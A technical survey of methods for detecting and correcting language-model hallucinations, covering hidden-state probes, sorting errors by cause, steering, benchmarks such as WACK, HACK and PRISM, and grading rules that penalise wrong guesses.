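Suppose a tester wants a probe that sorts one model's answers into correct answers, errors on known facts and errors on missing facts.

1. Run the model on several thousand questions and label each answer with the behavioural tests. The labels must come from the same model, since two models rarely make the same errors on known facts.
2. Save the hidden state of one chosen token at every layer.
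3. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets. Keep all versions of a question in the same set, or the probe could score well by recognising the question.
4. Train a linear probe at each layer, and use the validation set to choose the best layer.
5. Test the probe on new questions, then on other prompts and datasets.

With h as the hidden state, the probe computes a score for each label k:

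sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ.

The weights wₖ and the constant bₖ come from training, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score.

A hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers. With fewer training examples than that, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on new questions counts as evidence. The tester can also retrain the probe on shuffled training labels. If the probe still beats chance on the test set, information is leaking from the training data.

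### Before or after the answer

The hidden state of the last question token exists before the model writes anything, so a probe that reads it can give a warning in time for the model to decline or search for the answer. The probe can only estimate how likely the model is to go wrong, not whether a particular answer is correct. If a model gives "The Clash" a probability of 45% and "Oasis" 40%, the hidden state, and therefore the probe's estimate, is the same whichever name the software draws.

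The hidden state of the last answer token also contains information about the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared several token positions in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They let the models write freely, then used a language model to find the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table shows how well probes separated right from wrong answers on TriviaQA.

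| Token the probe reads (AUROC) | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Despite these scores, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, prefer to read the model's hidden states before it answers. A detector with access to the answer can judge its plausibility, as any reader could, so its success is weaker evidence that the hidden states show what the model has stored.

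Testers should train a probe on the same token it will read in use. Simhi and colleagues took probes trained on Mistral's last answer token and applied them to the last question token. At some layers the probes reached 60–70% accuracy on TriviaQA, but their accuracy was low on Natural Questions. Probes trained on the last question token worked better.

The best position also depends on the cause, since a misreading begins in the question and a snowballed error can only follow an earlier error.

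### Known facts against missing ones

The WACK study, which asks each question six times, comes closest to a detector of causes. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to separate three groups: correct answers to known questions, wrong answers to known questions, and wrong answers to questions where all six attempts had failed. They sampled up to 1,000 examples per group, used 70% for training, and took the probes' input from the last answer token.

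On TriviaQA, accuracy was around 50% with the truthful, persona and Alice-Bob prompts. It rose to 60–70% in the "snowballing" condition, where the prompt contained three wrong answers to other questions. Guessing among three equal groups would score 33%.

The groups weren't always equal, because the researchers used every available error when a model had made fewer than 1,000. Gemma made about 640 errors on known TriviaQA facts under the truthful prompts. If the other two groups had 1,000 examples each, always guessing one of those groups would be right about 38% of the time. The probes still did better than that, but a detector that is right half the time can't sort individual errors reliably.

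Simhi and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one prompt works on another, simplifying the task to separating errors on known facts from correct answers. Training on the snowballing prompts and testing on the Alice-Bob prompt lowered accuracy by about 5% on average at layer 15. In their follow-up, HACK, they again read the last answer token at layer 15, but used the truthful, persona, Alice-Bob and realistic prompts. Training a probe on one of these prompts and testing it on another lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

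They conclude that these errors share an underlying mechanism. But the probes could instead share a shortcut, because every prompt used questions from the same dataset, and some kinds of question may go wrong whatever the prompt. Both transfer tests also left out missing facts, so it remains unclear whether a probe can still identify the cause when the prompt changes.

Many researchers train detectors on generic data instead of a model's own errors. They pair each question with the correct answer and a false one, often written by another model. Simhi and colleagues built such a set with false answers from Mistral. Probes trained on it were always worse at detecting a model's errors on known facts than probes trained on that model's own answers. At the last question token, they did no better than chance and sometimes worse. Generic data can't provide training examples for that position, because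 the right and wrong versions have the same question and so the same hidden state.

Probes are most useful for errors that a model makes with high certainty, which detectors based on confidence tend to miss. In HACK, such cases made up 9–43% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Simhi and colleagues scored each method by the share of these errors it prevented:

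score = (high-certainty errors prevented) / (all high-certainty errors on known facts).

Ordinary probes did better than certainty-based methods, and special prompts did worst. A new probe, trained on data in which high-certainty errors made up 65% of the examples, beat the existing methods by 1–5%. Certainty-based methods had scored well on overall accuracy, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed their weakness.

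*Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (2024) uses a similar three-way division. Its perturbation-based method separates text that agrees with the model's knowledge, text that contradicts it, and text the model made up without relevant knowledge. The method detected hallucinations better than seven others across four datasets and four models.

### Predicting the pattern of repeated answers

Orgad and colleagues sorted errors by how a model's answers vary, without first deciding whether the model knows the fact. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and defined five patterns. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states of a single greedy answer. The last column of the table below adds the causes that each pattern could fit.

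| Pattern in 30 answers | AUROC across four models | Possible causes of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 | Any cause |
| Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 | An occasional failure of recall |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 | A stored falsehood, a steady misreading or failed recall |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 | Failed recall or a varying reading |
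| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 | A missing fact or weak recall |

The Boardwalk example, with The Clash at 45% and Oasis at 40%, would usually fall in the fourth row. In 30 samples, the model would name The Clash about 13 or 14 times and Oasis about 12 times.

The probes did worst on the third and fourth patterns, where knowing the cause would help most because the possible causes need different remedies. The high AUROC for scattered answers is less surprising, since a model that gives more than ten different answers has usually spread its probabilities widely. A tester should check whether the entropy of the next-token probabilities predicts scattered answers as well as the probes do.

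The researchers also used an error-detection probe to choose among the 30 answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups where the model had no preference for the right answer. If a probe picks "Oasis" from a set of mostly wrong answers, the model is less likely to be missing the fact, though the name may also be the best guess from the wording.

Their probes transferred between datasets that call for similar skills, such as TriviaQA and a set of questions about film roles, but across different kinds of task they rarely beat a detector that used only the model's output probabilities. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had found that probes failed to transfer between tasks that supply a source text. It left open whether the probes had fitted quirks of their datasets or whether no consistent signal exists. A tester who trains a probe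 on trivia should therefore label new examples before using the probe on medical questions.

### Stated doubt, disagreement and internal states

Detectors can also use signals outside the hidden states. Kim and colleagues tested seven existing detectors that estimate uncertainty on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Some use doubt stated in the reply, some use disagreement between samples, and some use signals from the model's internal states. Two of the seven combine two kinds of signal.

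The table gives the average share of wrong answers that the seven detectors missed, using Kim and colleagues' three labels. For the last column, the labelling tests included the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know."

| Label | Missed, labels without the invitation | Missed, labels with the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% |

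The detectors received only the original question in both cases, so the invitation changed the labels but not the detectors' input. Few confabulations remained after the invitation, and the detectors missed half of them.

Detectors vary widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, larger than the gap between any two labels' averages. The miss rates cover only wrong answers. A detector that flagged every reply would miss nothing, so a developer choosing a detector would also need its false-alarm rate on correct answers.

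Kim and colleagues rank the three kinds of signal without listing a miss rate for each:

- **Stated doubt** was best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no stated doubt.
- **Internal states** were best at detecting confabulations, and they detected these more often than semantic illusions however many paraphrases the researchers used for labelling.
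- **Disagreement between samples** was best at correcting semantic illusions. That isn't evidence that it detects them best.

Each group has only two to four detectors, and two detectors belong to two groups, so one unusual method could change the ranking. The advantage of internal states on confabulations is still plausible, because a model can give the same false answer repeatedly with high confidence.

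### Signals of a misread question

Several researchers have trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired ambiguous questions with clearer versions, such as "Who was the president in 1989?" with "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each question and trained a linear probe on these averages. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probe distinguished the ambiguous questions from the clearer ones with 91–97% accuracy.

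The signal seemed to be concentrated in very few neurons, the researchers' term for the individual numbers in a hidden state. They found one in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. Increasing the values of the three Llama neurons made the model decline or ask for clarification on 52% of the AmbigQA questions that it had answered directly.

Length may explain much of this result, because the clear versions add details and so tend to be longer. Some models have "massive activations", extremely large values at one or two positions in the hidden state. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) locates Mistral 7B's at position 2070, the same position as its supposed ambiguity neuron. *House of Cards* (2024) finds that a special marker at the start of the text triggers this activation in Mistral.

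If the value is M at the first token and close to 0 at the others, its average over T tokens is

M / T.

With M = 200, the average is 25 for a question of 8 tokens and 20 for one of 10. A probe could therefore tell the short question from the long one without any information about ambiguity. The change in behaviour doesn't rule this out, since altering such an important value could disturb many things the model does. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. A simple test would compare adding "in Russia" with adding a detail of the same length that leaves the question ambiguous.

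*FinInteract* (2026) reports that ambiguity in financial questions is linearly encoded in four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Its main comparison also adds clarifying text to one version of each question, so length may affect that result too. But in the two larger models, a separate probe identified the type of ambiguity, such as whether the question left open which entity it meant. Length alone is less likely to explain this, although the probe may be detecting wording typical of each type. The signal emerged towards the top layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues detected theirs before the fifth layer, so the two sets of probes may be picking up different signals.

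Even a perfect ambiguity probe wouldn't detect misreadings, because the Boardwalk question is ambiguous whether the model takes it to mean Manchester or Sheffield. To detect them, a tester would need to label each case by the reading the model used, for example by combining restatements with answers to the clear versions. The probe would then have to distinguish cases where the model used the intended reading from cases where it used another, with only ambiguous questions in both groups.

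There is less evidence on false premises. Wagner's probes could partly separate questions with false premises from sound ones, but that doesn't show whether they can identify wrong answers caused by accepting a false premise.

### Signals of a snowballed error

WACK's snowballing condition doesn't test for snowballed errors, because the false answers in its prompts were to other questions. The probe's 60–70% accuracy covers all three groups together. The probe had no label for errors caused by earlier ones, so its results can't show that hidden states distinguish a snowballed error from any other error on a known fact.

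A tester could build a better training set by applying the replacement test to the model's own replies. Errors that disappear with the true fact but remain with a different false one would count as snowballed. The tester would read the last token of each false claim and compare these errors with those that remain in every version. The two groups should come from similar positions in the reply. Otherwise, a probe could learn to recognise late sentences instead of snowballed errors.

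A detector for all four causes should also be able to detect more than one at once, since a single reply can combine several. Four separate yes-or-no probes would work better for such replies than one probe that must choose a single cause.

### What a detector may learn instead

A probe uses whatever separates the groups in its training data, which may have nothing to do with the cause. Seo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one set of factual questions differed sharply by topic, with many topics near 0% or 100%. A probe could do well on such data just by recognising the topic. It would then fail on a fact the model has learned in a field where it usually answers wrongly.

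They propose subtracting the part of a detector's performance that comes from the question alone:

A(model) ≈ A(question and model) − A(question).

A is a measure such as accuracy or AUROC. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and a detector given only the question has 0.80, the model's own state adds about 0.05. The subtraction can understate what the model's state adds, because a model may really know more about science than history, and the formula attributes all of that difference to the question.

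Popularity can mislead a tester in the same way. Suppose 80 of 100 unretrieved facts are about famous people, and 80 of 100 missing facts are about obscure people. A detector that relies only on fame would label 80% of the 200 facts correctly. Among famous people alone, it would label every error "unretrieved", so it could not tell the causes apart. This is a realistic danger, since Cheang and colleagues found that Wikipedia page views identified some kinds of error almost as well as probes did.

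The wording of the answers can also reveal the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple measure of text similarity reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. That measure needs the reference answer, so a tester without one can instead train a text classifier on the same questions and replies that the probe covers.

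On HaluBench, where the answers weren't in the prompt, two supervised probes reached about 0.91, while methods trained without correctness labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether replies agree with supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Probes can therefore detect some errors without obvious clues in the text, but a high score on one dataset is a poor predictor of performance on another.

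| What the probe may learn | How it can reveal the label | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt style | Some causes appear mainly under one prompt | Use every prompt for every label, then test on a new prompt |
| Topic | The model lacks more facts in some fields | Compare causes within each topic, and test a detector that uses only the question |
| Popularity | Missing facts are mostly about obscure subjects | Match the groups by page views |
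| Length | Clear questions are longer than ambiguous ones | Match lengths, or add details that don't clarify |
| Wording of the answer | Another model wrote the false answers | Use the model's own answers, and compare with a text classifier |

### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows which labels a detector mixes up. The invented example below has 100 answers of each kind and an overall accuracy of 51%, close to WACK's result with mild prompts.

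| True label | Predicted correct | Predicted error on a known fact | Predicted error on a missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Error on a known fact | 38 | 37 | 25 |
| Error on a missing fact | 15 | 25 | 60 |

The detector finds 60% of the errors on missing facts but only 37% of those on known facts. It predicts "error on a known fact" 92 times and is right 37 times (40%).

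That 40% depends on having equal groups. In the earlier tests of Llama on TriviaQA with truthful prompts, there were about 14,987 correct answers to known questions, 842 errors on known facts and 7,356 missing facts. Suppose the model answers all the missing ones wrongly and the detector makes mistakes at the same rates as in the table. It would predict "error on a known fact" for

0.30 × 14,987 + 0.37 × 842 + 0.25 × 7,356 ≈ 6,647

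answers. Only about 312 of these would be errors on known facts, so the label would be right about 5% of the time.

A tester who already knows which answers are wrong can leave out the correct ones. The label would then be right for 312 of 2,151 answers, or about 14%. The baseline without a detector is 10%, because 842 of the 8,198 errors concern known facts.

Among wrong answers that the detector predicts to be correct, about 22% (320 of 1,423) concern known facts, meaning facts the model can produce. That is about twice the rate among errors overall, so the tester could run the slower behavioural tests on these answers first.

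## Comparing one fix across different causes

Sorting wrong answers by cause takes a lot of work and is useful only if the causes need different remedies. To find out whether they do, a tester can apply one fix to errors of every kind and compare the share of each kind that it corrects. Several groups have run versions of this experiment. Others argue that it is unnecessary, because a model whose answers accurately reflected its uncertainty would need only one remedy.

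### A table to fill in

The experiment has four steps:

1. Collect one model's answers to a set of questions and label the wrong ones by cause. Keep the correct ones too.
2. Ask every question again with the fix in place.
3. Record whether each new answer is right, wrong or "I don't know".
4. Repeat the second and third steps with a neutral change instead of the fix, such as an extra sentence that asks for nothing.

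In the invented example below, the model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before the fix, which is an instruction to be accurate and to admit doubt. If any errors came from falsehoods the model had learned, they would need their own row.

| Before the fix | Number | Right after | "I don't know" after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 100 | 2 | 78 | 20 |
| Unretrieved fact | 200 | 130 | 30 | 40 |
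| Misread question | 60 | 3 | 1 | 56 |
| Snowballed error | 40 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Correct answer | 600 | 560 | 30 | 10 |

After the fix, 276 of the 400 wrong answers (69%) became either right or "I don't know". The rate was much lower for misread questions, where the fix changed the outcome in only 4 of 60 cases. Misread questions made up 15% of the errors before the fix and 45% of those that remained. The overall rate would therefore be much lower for users who often ask ambiguous questions. If misread questions made up 60% of the errors, the same fix would remove only about 36% of all errors.

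The last row shows that the fix also spoiled 10 correct answers and caused 30 over-refusals. Counting only hallucinations would leave out the over-refusals, and counting only correct answers would leave out the improvement on the 78 missing facts where the model now says it doesn't know.

The fourth step is needed because some errors would disappear after any change, as in the tests for snowballed errors. If the neutral sentence also corrects 40 of the 200 unretrieved facts, only about 90 of the fix's 130 corrections can be attributed to the fix itself.

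### Asking for accuracy

Simhi and colleagues ran part of this experiment in WACK, their six-answer test. They took 500 errors on facts the model knew and 500 on facts it lacked. Before each prompt, they added an instruction to "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise", whatever problems the text might contain. The table shows the percentage of errors this corrected. The middle columns are the four kinds of prompt that had led the model to get known facts wrong.

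| Model and questions | Known: truthful | Known: persona | Known: Alice-Bob | Known: wrong examples | Missing: all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 17.2 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 9.0 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 20.4 | 27.4 | 28.0 | 14.6 | 2.0–2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 19.4 | 27.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 16.6 | 24.4 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 1.2–2.0 |
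| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 27.4 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 49.2 | 0.8–3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 34.2 | 35.2 | 23.0 | 51.0 | 1.4–3.0 |

The instruction corrected 9–51% of errors on known facts and about 1–3% of errors on missing facts. Simhi and colleagues attribute the few corrections on missing facts to wrong labels.

A developer who tested the instruction on unsorted errors would hardly notice its effect. At the rates in the table, it would correct about 163 of the 842 errors Llama made on known TriviaQA facts under the truthful prompts, and about 118 of the 7,356 it made on missing facts. Together, these corrections cover 3.4% of all errors.

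Even for known facts, the instruction to be accurate may not be what corrects the errors. The truthful prompts are already ten rewordings of nearly the same request, so adding it again gave the model almost no new information. It still corrected 17–34% of the errors under those prompts, and Simhi and colleagues found that other wordings worked just as well. Perhaps any change to the prompt would do the same, which could be tested by adding a neutral sentence instead. If that corrected as many errors, errors on known facts would still respond differently from errors on missing facts, but the request for accuracy would not explain the corrections.

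The experiment also needs to include the questions the model already answered correctly. Llama gave roughly 14,987 correct answers to the known TriviaQA questions, and if the added instruction made 1.9% of them wrong, the losses would cancel all 281 corrections.

### Steering the hidden states

In HACK, Simhi and colleagues used a fix that changes the model's internal computation while it answers. The method, called steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal states:

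E′ = E + α(F − H).

E is the original vector, F is the average vector for correct answers, H is the average for wrong answers, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with E = (0.3, 0.5), F = (0.6, 0.2), H = (0.1, 0.4) and α = 2. The shift, α(F − H), is then (1.0, −0.4), and adding it to E gives E′ = (1.3, 0.1). The researchers applied such shifts to the 48 attention heads (parallel parts of the attention operation) that best separated right from wrong answers.

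On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of errors on facts the model held and 5–7% of errors on facts it lacked. The gap appeared in all three models and with all four kinds of prompt. Simhi and colleagues treat this as a check on their labels. They reason that steering adds no facts, so it can correct an error only if the model already holds the answer.

The researchers computed a separate steering vector, H, for each kind of error, whereas an ideal comparison would use the same fix for all of them. Using separate vectors probably makes the result stronger, since steering did worse on missing facts even with a vector made for them.

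But steering can also help a model that is guessing between two plausible names, because a shift may move it to the right one by luck. The model may also have stored some of the "missing" facts, even though six attempts with one wording failed to bring them out. That could be why steering corrected more of the "missing" facts than the accuracy instruction did. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how many corrections come from any disturbance to the model.

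### Fourteen published methods

Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They sorted the errors into three categories of their own: semantic illusions, which some rewording or change of settings corrects; confabulations, which stay confidently wrong through all such changes; and expressed uncertainty.

They measured correction only among the errors a method had flagged:

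correction rate = (flagged errors that the method corrected) / (errors that the method flagged).

A method that flags 70% of confabulations and corrects 20% of those fixes only 14% of all confabulations. The table gives average correction rates for methods based on uncertainty. The labels for the last column come from tests in which the model was invited to say "I don't know".

| Label | Labels without the invitation | Labels with the invitation |
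|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Kim and colleagues also grouped methods by when they act. Methods that act while the model is answering, or that check the answer afterwards, corrected almost no confabulations. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of them.

Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge often doesn't include the fact the model is missing, so it corrects fewer of these errors than one might expect. If a search for the Boardwalk returns a page about the building's architecture, the model still can't learn which band played there. A tester should therefore record whether the added text contains the answer. If it does and the model still wrongly names The Clash, the problem is how the model uses the text.

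The 20% is also an average over only three very different methods. One distils retrieved evidence for small models to use, another comes from a study of editing the knowledge in a model, and the third comes from Hao and colleagues' work on requests with several conditions. The average therefore doesn't measure the success rate of a good search engine.

The result suggests that outside knowledge can correct errors that rewording the question can't. As the researchers used more paraphrases for labelling, more of the facts the model could produce moved out of the confabulation group. If outside knowledge had been correcting only those facts, its success rate in that group should have fallen towards zero, but it fell only a little.

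Methods that add outside knowledge also corrected more semantic illusions than the other two groups did, so they come closest to a single remedy for both labels. Their drawback is that they add documents even where a new wording would have been enough, because they flagged all three kinds of error at similar rates.

### Is the comparison circular?

By definition, semantic illusions respond to a change of prompt and confabulations don't. A critic could therefore argue that the experiment's main finding, that prompts fix semantic illusions but not confabulations, is circular.

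Kim and colleagues reply that they used the paraphrases only for labelling. The methods under test received only the original question, not the labels or the other wordings. The gap also appeared with methods that use no paraphrasing, such as those that change how the model picks its next token. They conclude that the labels predict which fixes will work.

This answers the objection that the methods had access to the test used for labelling. However, any method that makes the model answer again, with or without paraphrases, still starts with an advantage on semantic illusions. About 13–17% of the tested variants of a typical semantic illusion produced the right answer, while no variants of a confabulation did. If asking again corrects about 15% of semantic illusions, that advantage may account for roughly half of the 29.5% in the table. WACK has a similar problem, because its errors on known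 facts come from questions the model had just answered correctly six times under another prompt.

The labels can still be useful, because a developer who learns from ten paraphrases that a cheap fix will probably work can avoid paying for a search system. But the gap between the two groups is weaker evidence that they have different causes inside the model.

A test for different causes should use labels that come from something other than prompting. Facts about events after the end of a model's training data are missing from the model. The Wikipedia-passage test by Calderon and colleagues identifies facts that the model has probably stored, even if no paraphrase of the question brings them out. The tester could keep only the questions that the model gets wrong in every paraphrase, so that asking again favours neither group, and then apply the same fix to both. If steering corrected more answers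 about stored facts than about missing ones, circularity couldn't explain the difference.

### When a fix for one error causes others

A fix can also make other kinds of error more common. PRISM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests for this with 9,448 questions and tasks in four groups:

- **Knowledge errors:** the model has stored something wrong or outdated.
- **Missing knowledge:** the model lacks the information.
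- **Reasoning errors:** the model has the facts but combines them wrongly.
- **Instruction-following errors:** the reply breaks a requirement such as a length limit or a required language.

The researchers tested 24 models and counted every lost point as hallucination. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average rate, 13.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 14.3%. Models with similar averages had different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate for missing knowledge, 5.6% compared with 12.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but its rate for reasoning errors was higher than Gemini's, 24.7% compared with 17.2%.

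Wu and colleagues compared fixes on Llama 3.1 8B. They changed the number of sample answers in the prompt, tried the version trained to follow instructions, and trained another version on worked solutions to school maths problems. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent.

| Kind of error | Original, one sample | Three samples | Trained on instructions | Trained on maths reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
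| Knowledge errors | 43.2 | 43.0 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Instruction-following errors | 35.3 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 61.9 |
| Reasoning errors (maths) | 95.0 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

Training on maths reduced maths errors by 5.9 percentage points but raised the other three error rates by 18 to 27 points. In the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Wu and colleagues conclude that fixes often improve some dimensions but worsen others.

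The table supports only one clear case of this, the maths training. Extra samples changed very little. Training on instructions lowered three rates and raised maths errors by only 0.2 points, which is one question out of 559. The damage from the maths training is large, but it may come from training a small model on one narrow set of problems. The model broke far more format rules afterwards, so it may have lost some of its general ability to answer, and a broader training set might have avoided this.

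PRISM's groups also don't match the causes that a tester of closed-book questions needs to separate. It has no group for facts that a model has stored but fails to recall, and most of its instruction-following tasks test the form of a reply, so they are of little use for detecting misread questions. Each question has the same label for every model. The group for missing knowledge includes questions about invented things and recent news. It also includes 254 questions from SciQ, a public set of science questions, and a large model can probably answer many of them from memory.

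### The case for a single remedy

Sorting errors by cause would matter less if a model could recognise when it might be wrong, whatever the reason. It could then decline to answer or add a warning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the main obstacle is how researchers grade models.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

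They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

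Suppose a model estimates that "The Clash" has a 45% chance of being right. Under ordinary grading, guessing earns 0.45 points on average. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so guessing loses 0.1 points on average and the model should say "I don't know". The rule is the same whether the doubt comes from a missing fact, weak recall or an ambiguous name. It also applies to models with search, since ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

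The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few dedicated hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Stating the threshold also lets evaluators check the model's behaviour. As t rises, a model with good estimates should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those answers right.

However, a model that abstains can also withhold correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, separate two properties of a confidence score. Calibration means answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Discrimination means right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold.

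In published tests on factual questions, confidence scores usually separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut that rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and this share fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95.

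They therefore recommend that models answer and state their doubt. Among 100 answers that each have a 60% chance of being right, abstaining would lose about 60 correct answers, while adding a phrase such as "I think, but I'm not sure" would keep them and warn the user about the rest. The stated doubt should match how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, a property they call faithful uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal through training.

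This is a strong case, because stating doubt requires no diagnosis and could make most kinds of error less harmful. But in the table at the start of this section, it would mainly move errors into the "I don't know" column. A user who reads "possibly The Clash" still hasn't learned that the band was Oasis, although the model might have given the right name if the question had been worded differently.

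Both papers also acknowledge limits that make the cause of an error matter again. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* leaves questions with an unstated meaning outside its definition of an error, so its argument doesn't cover a model that takes the Boardwalk to be in Sheffield. Yona and colleagues write that to express doubt well, a model needs to know why it is uncertain. "It depends on which club you mean" helps the user of an ambiguous question, while "I don't recall" suits a gap in knowledge. They also concede that confident errors, which they call "honest mistakes", would remain, and say that only more knowledge can correct them.

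### Errors made with certainty

HACK tests that last claim by looking for confident errors on facts the model already knows, which Simhi and colleagues call certainty misalignment. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

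For each measure, they chose the threshold T that minimised

(wrong answers with certainty above T) + (correct answers with certainty below T).

Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers made the threshold stricter than the natural mix would have. Even so, 9–43% of the errors on known facts were above it. For Mistral 7B, the share was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions when measured by first-token probability, and 11.2% and 20.0% when measured by semantic entropy.

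These high-certainty errors don't seem to be measurement noise. The researchers compared the sets of high-certainty errors that the same model made under different everyday prompts. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, Llama's sets on Natural Questions overlapped by 25.7% on average, compared with 5.1% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. About a fifth of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, but in the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

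Neither half of the single remedy works as described for these errors. A model that reports its certainty faithfully will state the wrong answer without a warning, and more knowledge won't help because the model already has the fact. Still, 57–91% of the errors on known facts fell below the certainty threshold, so reporting uncertainty could flag most of them. The models in HACK also weren't trained under a rule that penalises wrong answers. Such training might lower their certainty on questions they often get wrong, so the 9–43% of errors at or above the threshold isn't a fixed limit.

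Simhi and colleagues' CM-Score is the share of these errors that a fix prevents. The strict version counts only errors that are certain by all three measures, while the flexible version counts any error that is certain by at least one.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on known facts. Of these, 30 count as certain by at least one of three measures, and 10 by all three. A fix prevents 70 of the 100 errors, but only 12 of the 30 and 2 of the 10, so its overall success is 70% while its flexible CM-Score is 40% and its strict CM-Score is 20%. A fix that withheld every answer would score 100% on both versions, so reports need to give the CM-Score alongside the share of correct answers that the fix preserves.

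In HACK, certainty-based methods had weak CM-Scores partly because the score is defined on errors selected for high certainty. Special prompts, including one that asks the model to reflect on its answer, did worst, which the selection doesn't explain as easily. Probes did nearly as well on these errors as on errors in general, which suggests that hidden states contain some sign of error that the model's certainty doesn't reflect.

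Rewording the question could provide another warning. HACK measures certainty under one prompt at a time, so a model can be certain of "The Clash" under one wording and of "Oasis" under another. Sampling more answers to either wording wouldn't reveal the conflict. A model could warn users about some of these errors if developers based its stated doubt on how well its answers agree across wordings.

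## Training for missing and unretrieved facts

Most of the fixes compared so far work on a finished model. Further training changes the model's parameters and can affect any later answer, including answers that used to be right. If a fact is missing, the developer can train the model either to decline or to give the answer. If the fact is stored in the model but not retrieved, the training has to make the model better at producing it.

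### Teaching a model to decline

Refusal training uses fine-tuning, a short round of further training on example replies. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, describe a widely used recipe called R-Tuning:

1. Put a large set of training questions to the model.
2. Compare each answer with the answer key.
3. If the model was right, keep the correct answer as the target. If it was wrong, make "I don't know" the target.
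4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs of questions and targets.
5. Test it on new questions, counting refusals both where it used to be wrong and where it used to be right.

The fourth step lowers the loss

−Σ log P(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. Training therefore makes "I don't know" more probable after questions like the ones the model got wrong.

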